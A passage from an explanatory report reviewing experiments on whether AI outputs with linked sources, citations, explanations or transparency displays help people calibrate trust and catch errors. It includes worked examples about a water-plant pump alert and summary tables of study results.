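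The researchers report many of their results as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual ratings. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. Before people learned the answer, they trusted designs with source icons (d = 0.16) or confidence labels (d = 0.13) more than designs with percentages. No other difference in trust between designs was significant, so neither sources nor labels clearly did better than a plain answer. This doesn't contradict Li and Aral, because only about 1,040 people saw either the plain answer or the one with source icons alone, too few to detect such a small effect reliably.

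The topic affected people's ratings more than the indicator did. Each number below is the effect size (d) for how much higher people rated the first topic than the second, and a dash means there was no significant difference.

| | Gardening over medical | Maths over medical | Gardening over maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, before the reveal | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Overall impression, before the reveal | 0.18 | – | 0.21 |
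| Perceived accuracy (people shown a confidence level) | 0.16 | 0.16 | – |
| Overall impression, after the reveal | 0.16 | 0.13 | – |

Warren and colleagues found that people rated high-confidence answers as slightly more accurate than low-confidence ones (3.77 against 3.62). This effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. It also did not vary significantly by topic, so this test doesn't support their suggestion that confidence indicators worked less well for medical questions.

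Once people learned whether the answer was right, the design no longer had a significant effect on their trust or overall impression. The difference in trust between right and wrong answers grew from 0.08 to 1.94, which is about twelve times the largest effect any design had on initial trust.

This matters most for operators who rarely find out whether an output was right. A technician who has pump 3 opened the next morning will see whether the bearing was worn, and after a few such checks will probably judge the system more by its record than by its links. An intelligence analyst may wait years for an answer or never get one, so the first impression can last. However, participants in this experiment saw a static screenshot and had no decision to make, so they had little reason to study the sources. That may partly explain why the effects were so small.

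### Whether the extra trust goes to right answers

Li and Aral tested whether bad references would lower trust. For seven of the nine answers, they made a version with one good link replaced by a broken link (five answers) or an irrelevant one (two answers). Each person in the reference group saw three of these altered versions. Trust fell by 0.02 points, which could easily be chance. People spent the most time on the first answer they saw, but a bad link there made no detectable difference either. Trust was therefore insensitive to the quality of a link, but the experiment didn't test whether trust followed the accuracy of the answers, because the text of each answer stayed the same.

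Google's answer on how governments fight inflation included higher spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and it cited an article about seven ways governments fight deflation. Readers could have spotted the error from the article's title, yet they trusted the answer more with the source than without it. Inflation was one of three topics on which references significantly raised trust. The vaccine answer also contained an error, but references had no significant effect on trust in it.

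Ding and colleagues gave some participants random citations, taken from other people's questions. Random citations produced 0.27 points less trust than relevant ones, so participants noticed some difference. This group saw only random citations for the whole session, while Li and Aral altered one link in some answers, which may explain the different results. Ding and colleagues also report that random citations raised trust compared with no citations, but their figures support this only weakly. Relevant citations added 0.39 points, so random ones added about 0.13, which is probably within the range expected by chance for groups of this size.

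In the same experiment, people who checked a citation trusted the answer less. The researchers connect this with the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting somebody means not monitoring them. But this is a correlation, so checking may have lowered people's trust or resulted from doubts they already had. The experiment also can't show whether trust was deserved, because no one marked the chatbot's answers as right or wrong.

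Kim and colleagues controlled whether the chatbot's answers were right. The table shows how often, on average, people gave the same answer as the chatbot, along with the sensitivity (d′) and bias (c) calculated from those averages.

| What the chatbot showed | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
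| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible than the right ones. Without sources, people accepted the chatbot's wrong answers more often than its right ones (negative sensitivity). With sources, they accepted right answers slightly more often than wrong ones. Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept the chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong.

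When there was no explanation, sources also raised people's ratings of how well the chatbot justified its answer, by 1.87 points on a 7-point scale for right answers and by 1.09 for wrong ones, a smaller difference than there should have been. When the chatbot was wrong, people with sources were more confident in their final answers (5.43 out of 7, against 4.92 without sources), although only 32% of those answers were correct.

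Some of the explanations contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but listed populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation was contradictory and 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions occurred in only three of the twelve questions, so other features of those questions may account for some of the difference.

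When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened at least one source link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but opened none. Those who opened a link still accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time. Across all answers with sources, people spent roughly twice as long on a question when they opened one (2.11 minutes against 1.08). Both differences may reflect more careful participants being more likely to click.

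The third premise is therefore partly true in this experiment, where conditions were favourable. The linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so a reader could use them to discover that the chatbot was wrong. Errors would be harder to catch if they came from the source itself, or if the cited page covered the right subject but didn't settle the question.

### Airport officers and intelligence analysts

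The Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST) is a checklist for AI systems, adapted from the standards that American intelligence agencies apply to their analysts' reports. Users score a system from 1 to 4 on each of nine criteria, including whether it identifies its sources, expresses uncertainty and considers alternatives. To validate the checklist, Salehi, Ba and colleagues built a high-rated and a low-rated version of each of two tools and had professionals use them (*Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*).

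The first tool, Facewise, compares the photograph on a passenger's identity document with a live one and reports whether they match. The high-rated version also checked the document's expiry date, showed the AI's confidence and offered a page of details, including how well the algorithm performs. The analysis covered 146 security officers from three American airports. Each officer judged 80 pairs of faces, half of them chosen to be difficult.

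The second tool, READIT, summarises news articles and other reports. The high-rated version let analysts read the original documents, view groups of related topics and see how closely the topics matched. The low-rated version had neither the complete articles nor the topic groups. Twenty-three analysts from the US Department of Homeland Security used one version or the other for about an hour to look for a terrorist threat in a fictional city, and wrote a 250-word report. The researchers had planted misleading documents that pointed to other plausible threats.

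An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference between the two versions.

| | Officers, low-rated | Officers, high-rated | Analysts, low-rated | Analysts, high-rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total checklist score (9 to 36) | 21.0 | 26.5* | 19.9 | 27.8* |
| Trust in Automation Scale (1 to 7) | 4.18 | 4.62* | 4.42 | 5.11 |
| Second trust questionnaire | 4.00 | 4.26 | 3.73 | 4.57 |
| Performance | 75% correct | 77% correct | 3.33 out of 5 | 2.82 out of 5 |
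| Average response time | 11.3 seconds | 13.3 seconds* | 214 seconds | 274 seconds |

The officers trusted the high-rated version more on one questionnaire but not significantly more on the other. The analysts' overall trust scores did not differ significantly between versions on either questionnaire, but they found the high-rated version more credible and rated it higher on the second questionnaire's questions about the system's purpose. With only 23 analysts, the study could have missed even a fairly large difference.

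Joint performance did not improve significantly with either tool. Both versions of Facewise used the same algorithm, so the officers' extra trust can't have come from better advice. The algorithm was right on about 60% of the difficult pairs and more than 95% of the easy ones, or roughly 78% overall. Officers using it scored 75% to 77%, which suggests that on average neither version helped them do better than the algorithm alone. The high-rated version also made them 18% slower.

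Salehi and colleagues found that people who gave a system a high checklist score tended to trust it, and concluded that the checklist can help designers build systems people will trust. But the same people gave both ratings at the end of the same session, so anyone who simply liked the tool would have scored it well on both. The researchers left open whether the trust was appropriate. Because the high-rated versions added many features at once, the results don't isolate the effect of access to the source documents.

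### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a sound source can produce undeserved trust if the operator already knows what is in it and counts it again as independent confirmation. Researchers call this double counting "correlation neglect."

Suppose the technician at the water plant thinks a worn bearing and cavitation are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. The dashboard then shows a rise in bearing temperature, which is four times as likely with a worn bearing as with cavitation. The odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Next, an AI alert attributes the problem to the bearing and links to the temperature record. If the system used only that record, the alert adds no new evidence and the technician should stay at 80%. A technician who treats the alert as a second, independent sign multiplies by four again and reaches 16 to 1, or 94%. If the plant's rule is to stop a pump at 90% certainty,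 the technician would stop this one even though the evidence supports only 80%.

Usually the overlap is partial. Suppose the system also read the motor current, which provides separate information and doubles the odds of a worn bearing. The correct odds are then 8 to 1 (89%), but counting the temperature twice gives 32 to 1 (97%).

On 30 November 2026 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced a mathematical framework that covers the error of treating an AI's agreement as independent evidence, along with the more general one of trusting an AI too much or too little. Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Amine Bennouna, who compares the effect to an echo chamber because an AI that repeats what people already think makes them surer without giving them new evidence. Sky News Arabia describes the researchers' hypothetical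 example of a radiologist who makes a wrong diagnosis and takes the AI's agreement as an independent check. According to the framework, a person and an AI can do worse together than either would alone when their information overlaps heavily and the person ignores the overlap.

The researchers applied the framework to people's answers to questions on physics, mathematics and moral dilemmas. AI help improved accuracy overall, and adjusting how much people trusted the system added another 2.6 percentage points. Infobae reports that participants tended to use the AI too little where it could have helped them. The 2.6-point gain came from correcting trust, so it doesn't measure how often people count evidence twice or how much harm that does.

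Links can reduce double counting, because they let the technician see that the alert used the temperature record already on the dashboard. An alert could make this easier by separating the records the technician has already opened from the new ones. But a list of links can hide overlap between sources. Five news stories may all repeat one press release, and two sensors may share a faulty power supply. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one, so they didn't seem to treat each extra citation as further support for the answer.

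### Trusting a source without opening it

People trust many sources without opening them, often with good reason. If an alert cites a temperature sensor that the plant calibrated last week, the technician can reasonably believe the reading without looking up the record. On this view, low click rates are not a concern if the publisher is reliable.

A reliable publisher doesn't guarantee a reliable AI answer. The AI system also has to report the source accurately, and the information has to be current and relevant to the case. In the September 2026 audit of health questions, cited pages supported only about 57% of the statements that the researchers could check, however good the publishers were.

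Readers who rely on sources they haven't opened may accept wrong answers as readily as right ones. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants who had links but ignored them accepted 74.8% of right answers and 75.8% of wrong ones. The linked pages were mostly reliable, but the researchers had attached them to right and wrong answers alike.

A link that an operator hasn't opened justifies more trust only if right outputs have such links more often than wrong ones. Suppose 70% of a system's alerts are right, and it attaches a link to a trusted record in 95% of right alerts and 90% of wrong ones. Seeing the link then raises the chance that the alert is right from 70% to only 71%. If the system instead linked to records from the same source only after checking that they supported the alert, so that 95% of right alerts but only 30% of wrong ones had links, the chance would rise to 88%.

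A technician can't work out these percentages from a screen, but an engineer can estimate them by checking a random sample of alerts. If every link in a sample of 100 alerts supports its claim, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all alerts have a link that doesn't. The technician could then reasonably leave most links unopened, at least until somebody updates the software or replaces the sensors.

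## Whether attached evidence helps people catch AI errors

An engineer who samples a hundred alerts can tell a technician how often the links are reliable, but the technician still has to spend time checking tonight's alert to find out whether its links are. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that material shown with an AI's advice improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the advice, and that most such material doesn't help with that.

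Their clearest example is a maze. If an AI system reports only that a maze can be solved, a person can either believe it or solve the maze. If the system also draws the path, the person only has to follow the line and check that it crosses no walls. A passage from a trusted source makes the answer to a simple factual question, such as where Einstein was born, similarly easy to check. Highlighting the words that led a model to classify a film review as positive doesn't show whether the classification is right, because the reader still has to weigh the whole review.

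Recommendations that compare options are harder to verify. If the AI claims that one of three exits is the nearest, Fok and Weld expect that drawing the path to that exit won't help much, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit would. They did not test this. The pump alert is also comparative because it attributes the fault to a worn bearing rather than cavitation. The technician therefore needs a record that distinguishes the two, such as suction pressure, and not just proof that the bearing is warm. Also, a person who finds an error may still have to solve the whole problem. A drawn path that crosses a wall shows that the AI made a mistake, but the maze may still have a way through.

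Fok and Weld list 29 earlier comparisons of people working with AI explanations. They judge that the explanation let people verify the answer in five of them, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The two together did better than either alone in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did as well with just a recommendation and a confidence score. However, Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations counted as verifiable. An experiment that set in advance how much effort checking takes would give stronger evidence.

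### When a check is worth its cost

The decision to check can be written as a rule. Let p be the chance that the output is wrong, q the chance that a check would reveal the error, and L the loss from acting on a wrong output. A check is worthwhile when

p × q × L > cost of checking.

Suppose that a technician who stops pump 3 on a wrong alert loses half an hour of work (L = 1,800 seconds), and that opening the linked records takes 40 seconds and exposes 80% of errors (q = 0.8).

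| Chance that the alert is wrong | Expected saving from a check | Cost of the check | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 144 seconds | 40 seconds | 104 seconds |
| 2.8% | 40 seconds | 40 seconds | 0 |
| 1% | 14.4 seconds | 40 seconds | −25.6 seconds |

At a 1% error rate, a technician who checks 100 alerts spends 4,000 seconds to save about 1,440. If a better link cut each check to 10 seconds, checking would save time overall, even at that error rate. Checking with the slow link would also be worthwhile if a wrong decision could cut off the town's water, because L would be far larger.

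Attached evidence can help by making a check easier or more likely to find the error. Some things that look like evidence do neither. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of 489,283 chatbot responses and the messages that followed them, distinguishes wording that suggests evidence exists from a link that lets people inspect it. A sentence that begins "according to the official report" leaves the reader to find the report. Asking the chatbot to confirm its claim is quick, but the system is then checking its own claim, so q may be very low.

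The rule leaves out the harm a check can do. People sometimes misread sound evidence and reject a correct output. If that happens in 5% of checks on correct alerts and each mistake wastes ten minutes, then when 1% of alerts are wrong, the average loss is about 30 seconds per check (0.99 × 0.05 × 600). That is twice the expected saving, so checking would make things worse even if it took no time.

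Operators also have to guess p, the share of alerts that are wrong. A technician who believes p is 1% when it is actually 10% will skip checks that would have saved 104 seconds each. Experience corrects such beliefs slowly. In the example, the technician would need to see about 107 correct alerts in a row to be 95% confident that p was below the break-even point of 2.8%.

The rule complicates the usual definition of overreliance, which counts every AI error a person accepts. A technician who skips a 40-second check at a 1% error rate and misses an error has overrelied by that definition but made a sensible choice. Fok and Weld object to the definition for this reason, and would call reliance appropriate when people accept advice from a system they can expect to outperform them, even if the advice turns out to be wrong. Experiments almost always use the usual definition because accepted errors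 are easy to count. Their overreliance rates therefore measure how many errors got through, which a plant manager needs to know, but not whether people were careless.

### Changing the cost of checking on purpose

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people respond to the effort that checking takes. American crowdworkers had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In the first experiment (340 people), half saw only the suggested exit, and the other half also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

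In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, which people could solve easily without the drawn path, the path made no difference to how often they accepted wrong suggestions. It made no clear difference at 25 by 25 either. At 50 by 50, where solving the maze took a lot of work, people with the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall. One explanation is that a check is attractive when it takes much less effort than doing the task.

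The researchers then made the same information harder to use by replacing the drawn path with written directions ("left, up, right" and so on), which people had to trace through the maze themselves. People accepted more wrong suggestions with the directions than with the drawn path, and about as many as people who saw no explanation. In another version, the path changed colour where it broke through a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. However, only 15 people saw that version, and each received about three wrong suggestions.

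In a fourth experiment, with 114 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the reward for a correct answer. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the reward was 50 cents than when it was one cent. Most participants in these studies receive a flat fee and lose nothing by being wrong, so a technician who would be held responsible for a flooded pump room might check more than they do.

Mazes are also a favourable case because the walls were visible, so the drawn path exposed every AI mistake. An explanation in words can hide such a mistake by describing a wall as a door.

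### Full article, three passages or an AI explanation

In March 2026, Irons and colleagues reported an experiment on this choice. They gave 162 American crowdworkers 15 AI answers each to judge, five about each of three science news articles on endangered animals. The five answers covered where the article's study took place, the technology it used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong.

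The model's real answers were all accurate, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong answers and edited them to match the right ones in style and detail. For a study that used motion-activated cameras in Scotland, for example, the wrong answers were drones with thermal cameras and a site in Alberta, Canada.

One group of 54 could open the full article, another saw three retrieved paragraphs for each answer, and the last saw an AI explanation meant to justify the answer. The results below are published averages, except the four rows marked "calculated", which are derived from the accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming exactly 30% of answers were wrong.

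| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers rejected (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Sensitivity, d′ (calculated) | 1.97 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
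| Bias, c (calculated) | −0.35 | −0.07 | −1.15 |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Confidence in own judgement (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Workload (0 to 20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |

People given the explanation missed most of the errors and were significantly worse at detecting them than either other group, yet they were just as confident and trusted the AI more. Overall accuracy still did not differ significantly between the groups, because people with the explanation accepted nearly every right answer and most answers were right. The explanation was also the fastest format, so it would look like the best one if judged only on speed and overall accuracy.

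The calculated sensitivities are surprisingly close, so people in all three groups could tell right answers from wrong ones about equally well. The formats mainly changed how readily people accepted an answer. This conclusion is somewhat tentative because the sensitivities come from group averages, and small changes in acceptance rates can shift them. If people with the explanation had accepted 97% of right answers instead of 98%, their d′ would have been 1.64.

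The best format depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Per 100 answers, people with passages accepted about two fewer wrong answers than people with the full article, but rejected nearly five more right ones. Passages were therefore safer than the full article if accepting a wrong answer did more than about 2.2 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. People took about eight seconds longer per answer with passages than with the explanation, or nearly 13 minutes longer per 100 answers. Over those 100 answers, they caught 12 more errors and rejected about 10 more right answers.

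If the system were seldom wrong and people kept the same habits, they would reject more right answers for each error they caught. With a system that erred 5% of the time, people shown passages would reject 15 right answers for every four errors they caught, while people shown the explanation would reject about two for every two errors. In practice, people would probably become more accepting as they learned that the system was reliable, but an operator who was too suspicious of a reliable system could delay many correct decisions.

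Irons and colleagues connect their result with older research on automation, which found that people usually do better when automation gathers information for them. When it also recommends a decision, they tend to stop following the task closely and find it harder to notice errors. The passages only provide information, while the explanation is in effect a second recommendation. That would explain why the two formats had such different effects on error detection, though both were short and quick to read.

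The trust ratings fit this account. People who saw the explanation trusted it no more than others trusted the passages or the article, but they trusted the AI that produced the answers much more than the others did. Across all participants, those who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its answers (a correlation of 0.57). Irons and colleagues suggest that the influence may run in both directions, since people who have accepted most of a system's answers may conclude that it is usually right.

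#### Simple facts and summaries

The researchers also compared simple answers, such as a location, with synthesized ones, which listed several items or summarized a finding. All groups were about equally accurate on simple answers, but on synthesized answers, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the explanation. They also did better than people with passages, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

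People given the explanation were especially likely to accept synthesized answers, while people given passages accepted fewer of them than people given the full article. Three paragraphs may not cover everything in an answer such as a list of threats to an animal, and Irons and colleagues speculate that people rejected answers they couldn't fully confirm. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that short passages are better suited to checking a sensor reading than a diagnosis that draws on six records.

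#### Who stayed in the analysis

These figures describe people who used the support they had. In the article group, Irons and colleagues excluded any article that a participant never opened. In the other groups, they excluded an article if the participant had looked at the support for fewer than four of its five answers. They also excluded articles finished in under 30 seconds, and replaced anyone who had two or more of their three articles excluded. These exclusions are reasonable for comparing formats, but they remove the most common failure, which is not looking at the evidence at all. In Kim and colleagues' study, most people never opened a link.

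The times cover only correct judgements, which probably makes people in the explanation group look faster than they were. About 15% of the correct judgements in that group were rejections of wrong answers, compared with 26% in the article group and 29% in the passage group. If rejecting an answer takes longer than accepting one, the explanation group's average time was lower partly because it included a smaller share of rejections.

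No group saw the AI's answers without any support, so the experiment can't show how much passages help compared with no support. The participants were members of the public with no stake in the result, and Irons and colleagues point out that professional data curators might be less inclined to accept an AI's explanation.

### Adding passages to an explanation

Three years earlier, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, which used GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than current ones. Eighty crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, each judged whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be misleading, and half of the 20 were true.

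People who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time. Ten retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs raised this to 73%, and an AI explanation that included a verdict raised it to 74%. Reading the explanation took 1.01 minutes per claim, compared with 2.53 minutes for the paragraphs. The AI's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table separates the claims the AI judged correctly from the rest, including for the groups that never saw its verdict.

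| What people saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| AI explanation | 87% | 35% |
| AI arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Ten passages and AI explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its explanation did worse than people with no help. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Those who did catch an error often noticed that the explanation contradicted itself, for example by calling a claim false and then giving facts that supported it. GPT-3.5 commonly made this mistake. A model that contradicts itself less often would give readers fewer chances to catch its errors this way.

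Asking the AI to argue both sides reduced overreliance, but it lowered accuracy when the AI's single explanation would have been right. The AI could make a persuasive case for a false claim. Given the claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, it wrote one text saying he ranked third and another saying he ranked fifth. Fifth is correct, but readers could not tell from the texts which to believe.

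The most important comparison for evidence-linked outputs is between the third and last rows. Both groups saw the same AI verdicts, but only the last group also saw the source passages, and its explanations cited particular passages. On the claims the AI got wrong, accuracy was 43% with passages and 35% without, a difference that could easily be chance with 16 people per group. Even if the difference is real, it is small for the extra time involved. Reading both the explanation and the passages took about 1.7 minutes longer per claim. The AI got 22% of claims wrong, so an eight-point gain on those means fewer than two extra correct judgements per hundred claims, each requiring more than an hour and a half of additional reading.

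Ten paragraphs of almost 190 words each are a lot to read, so part of the extra time comes from the design. In Irons and colleagues' study, people took only about eight seconds longer with three passages than with an explanation. But the researchers never showed passages and an explanation together, so they didn't test whether passages protect people from a persuasive wrong explanation shown alongside them.

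Si and colleagues' results also show that better presentation can't make up for missing evidence. For 18.5% of the claims, the ten passages lacked some of the evidence needed. The AI was wrong about 32% of those claims, compared with about 20% of the others, and people shown the passages did worse on them too. These claims accounted for roughly a quarter of all the AI's errors. Similarly, if a pump alert omits the suction pressure record, an operator who checks only the attached evidence is unlikely to find the error.

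### Evidence one click away

People look at evidence much more often when it is close at hand. In January 2026, Warren and colleagues published the fact-checking experiment whose interface resembled a news dashboard. Each of the 208 crowdworkers evaluated eight claims. For each claim, they saw the AI's verdict and certainty, and could open two evidence documents without leaving the screen. They then chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. The AI was right about half the claims. After five minutes, the evidence and explanation disappeared and people had to decide.

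In this experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Participants also named the evidence more often than anything else as a basis for their decisions. Warren and colleagues suggest that putting the documents inside the interface made them easier to use than links to outside websites. That fits the idea that people consider how much effort checking takes. The task may also have contributed, because participants knew they were evaluating an AI's fact-checks and were not asking questions out of curiosity.

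People who opened the evidence did not always catch the error. Participants used the AI's prediction in 35.7% of the cases where it was wrong and declined to use it in 26.6% of the cases where it was right. The 35.7% figure may understate how often they missed errors, because they could choose "do more research" without having found a mistake. A participant who was unsure about everything could choose that option every time without penalty, whereas a technician who does more research on a vibrating pump leaves it running in the meantime.

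The groups differed only in the explanation they saw. One group saw a justification of the verdict, another saw the reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only a restatement of the verdict and certainty score.

| | Justifies the verdict | Explains the uncertainty | No real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Used right predictions | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
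| Used wrong predictions | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |

People read less of the evidence when they had an explanation, but the differences in how often they used the AI's predictions were small enough to be due to chance. Irons and colleagues found a worse result for explanations. One reason for the difference may be that the explanations here quoted specific parts of the documents, so participants could compare the two, and some reported spotting flaws in the AI's logic this way. Another may be that participants could still read the documents, whereas Irons and colleagues' explanation group had no access to the article.

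Warren and colleagues gave the evidence to every participant, so their experiment can't show whether it reduced the use of wrong advice, or by how much. That would require a comparison group that saw the same predictions without the documents. People who used the evidence more did trust the AI less, but they may have read it because they were already suspicious. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

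The design also made checking easier than it would be at work. Each claim had two selected documents, and the researchers told participants that the evidence was reasonably reliable. But they removed the source names, which led some people to judge reliability by whether a document contained statistics. An operator can usually judge a record by the sensor or department it came from.

In early test sessions, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true, with no time limit. Some participants concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI, because they could answer from the evidence alone. The researchers then changed the question and added a time limit to draw attention back to the AI's output. Only three people took part in these sessions, but if operators with time to spare do the same, the useful part of an evidence-linked output may be the selection of documents, whether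 or not the AI's conclusion comes with it.

### Links from single phrases and numbers

A link from a phrase to the exact part of the source should make checking even easier. Two experiments gave people the same text and source, with and without such links. Both found that people worked faster with the links, but only one found that they caught more errors.

In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) had a language model write summaries of basketball games, using references to cells in a table of statistics in place of most numbers. Software then filled in the values. When readers moved the mouse over a number, they saw which cell it came from. Sixty people recruited online each judged whether four summaries agreed with the table, two with these links and two without, and earned a reward for correct answers.

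With the links, people took 20% less time and found the task easier, but they were no more likely to spot an error. Each person judged only four summaries, about half of them correct, so each version had roughly 60 wrong summaries. A test of that size could miss a difference of 15 percentage points. Still, people became about 5% more confident, with no sign that they became more accurate.

*Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) found a much larger benefit. When readers hovered over a phrase in an AI summary written for patients, the corresponding words in the original medical note lit up. Twenty people, many of them from a hospital's patient advisory council, answered questions about four notes whose summaries contained real mistakes by GPT-4. Each person had this highlighting for only two of the notes.

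| | With links | Without links |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, summary with errors | 70% | 12.5% |
| Average time, summary with errors | 1.8 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| Correct answers, summary without errors | 90% | 75% (difference not significant) |

The first row represents 28 correct answers out of 40 with the links, compared with 5 out of 40 without them. People were also faster with the links, but no more confident, so they evidently did not realise how badly they were doing on the notes without links.

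The questions probably made the links look more useful than they would be in ordinary reading. Kambhamettu and colleagues wrote each question so that answering it required noticing the disagreement between summary and note, which directed people to the part of the text that contained the mistake. A nurse reading a summary at the end of a shift wouldn't have that guidance. The participants were also mostly patients, with a median age of 60, who needed help with the medical language. A clinician might find the same contradiction without a link.

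A language model had matched the phrases to the notes. Doctors reviewed 159 of the resulting links and judged 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong. Doctors could correct faulty links before patients saw them, but reviewing one summary of about 150 words took 10 to 25 minutes. That is practical for a leaflet that thousands of people will read, but too slow for an alarm.

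The kind of error may explain why the two experiments' results conflict. In the medical summaries, the link led to the passage about the same subject, which contradicted the summary. In the basketball summaries, the researchers created errors by replacing one reference with another that had a similar value. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' links then led to the wrong cell, where the number matched the text exactly. Readers could catch the error only by noticing that the cell recorded, for example, rebounds when the sentence was about assists.

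The same kind of error could easily happen in a plant. Suppose a pump has a bearing at each end, and an alert reports 71 °C at the one nearest the motor. The linked record does show 71 °C, but that reading is from the bearing at the far end. A hurried technician takes the matching number as confirmation and stops looking. The technician would be more likely to catch the error if the display showed the sensor's name and position beside the reading, with the other bearing's reading next to it.

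## Showing vehicle, ship and plant operators the reasons for automated advice

A link to the right temperature record lets the technician check a reading, but it doesn't show what the alert system did with that reading. The system might have compared it with the limit for a different pump. Automation transparency, the display of a system's reasoning, can expose that kind of mistake. Researchers have tested such displays mainly in tasks involving military vehicles, aircraft and nuclear plants. These tasks are closer to operators' work than judging a chatbot's answers, although most of the participants were students.

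### Goals, reasons and projected results

Designers most often follow the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues published through the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The model has three levels, and a display at a higher level includes everything from the lower ones.

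| Level | What the display adds | In the pump alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's goal and proposed action | Keep the mains supplied: start pump 4, stop pump 3 |
| 2 | The reasons for the proposal | Vibration and bearing temperature have risen together, which suggests wear |
| 3 | The projected results and their uncertainty | Pressure will dip briefly after the switch; without it, the bearing will probably fail by 03:15 |

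A transparency display, like linked sources, gives the operator something to compare with the advice. It is a form of explanation, because the stated reasons come from the system itself rather than from linked records. But it can reveal an omission that links would not show, because a full list of the calculation's inputs would show whether the system had used suction pressure. This works only if the display reports the calculation accurately and the technician can also see the suction reading.

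### One mission with the Recommender

Psychologists at the University of Western Australia have run a series of experiments in which people choose one of two uninhabited vehicles for a mission. The vehicles travel by land, water or air. Participants compare them on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them. Lower scores are better on all three criteria, and each mission weights the criteria differently.

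In an invented mission, travel time counts for 80% and the other two capabilities for 10% each. A map shows that an aerial vehicle needs 20 minutes and a ground vehicle 24. The map also has four symbols for conditions such as rain, which matter only on a vehicle's path. A storm on the aerial vehicle's path adds 10 minutes, so the ground vehicle is the better choice.

An automated aid called the Recommender makes the same calculation and offers its choice as Plan A and the other vehicle as Plan B. In this example, its calculation omits the storm, so it recommends the aerial vehicle. With low transparency, the participant sees this recommendation and a table with taller rows for the more important capabilities. With high transparency, the table also labels the aerial vehicle "better" on time, and a bar chart shows its calculated time of 20 minutes inside a green outline. The only signs of the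 error are the uncorrected time and the lack of a storm symbol above the bar, and the participant has to compare the chart with the map to notice them.

In other missions, the Recommender counts the storm but adds too little time, for example 3 minutes instead of 10, so the chart shows the right symbol but the wrong number. The researchers also put harmless mistakes into a tenth of the missions where the advice was right, so that people couldn't just reject Plan A whenever they spotted an error.

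The map, the weights and the recommendation are the same in both versions, so the comparison isolates the effect of showing the reasons. It also tests transparency under favourable conditions, because the chart always shows accurately what the aid did. The reasons a language model writes after reaching an answer may not match how it reached that answer.

### What the reasons changed

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 undergraduates completed 100 missions with low transparency and 100 with high transparency, in varying order. They had up to 25 seconds per mission, and the automated aid was right 75% of the time.

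| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Bias, c | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time per correct decision | 11.67 seconds | 10.68 seconds |
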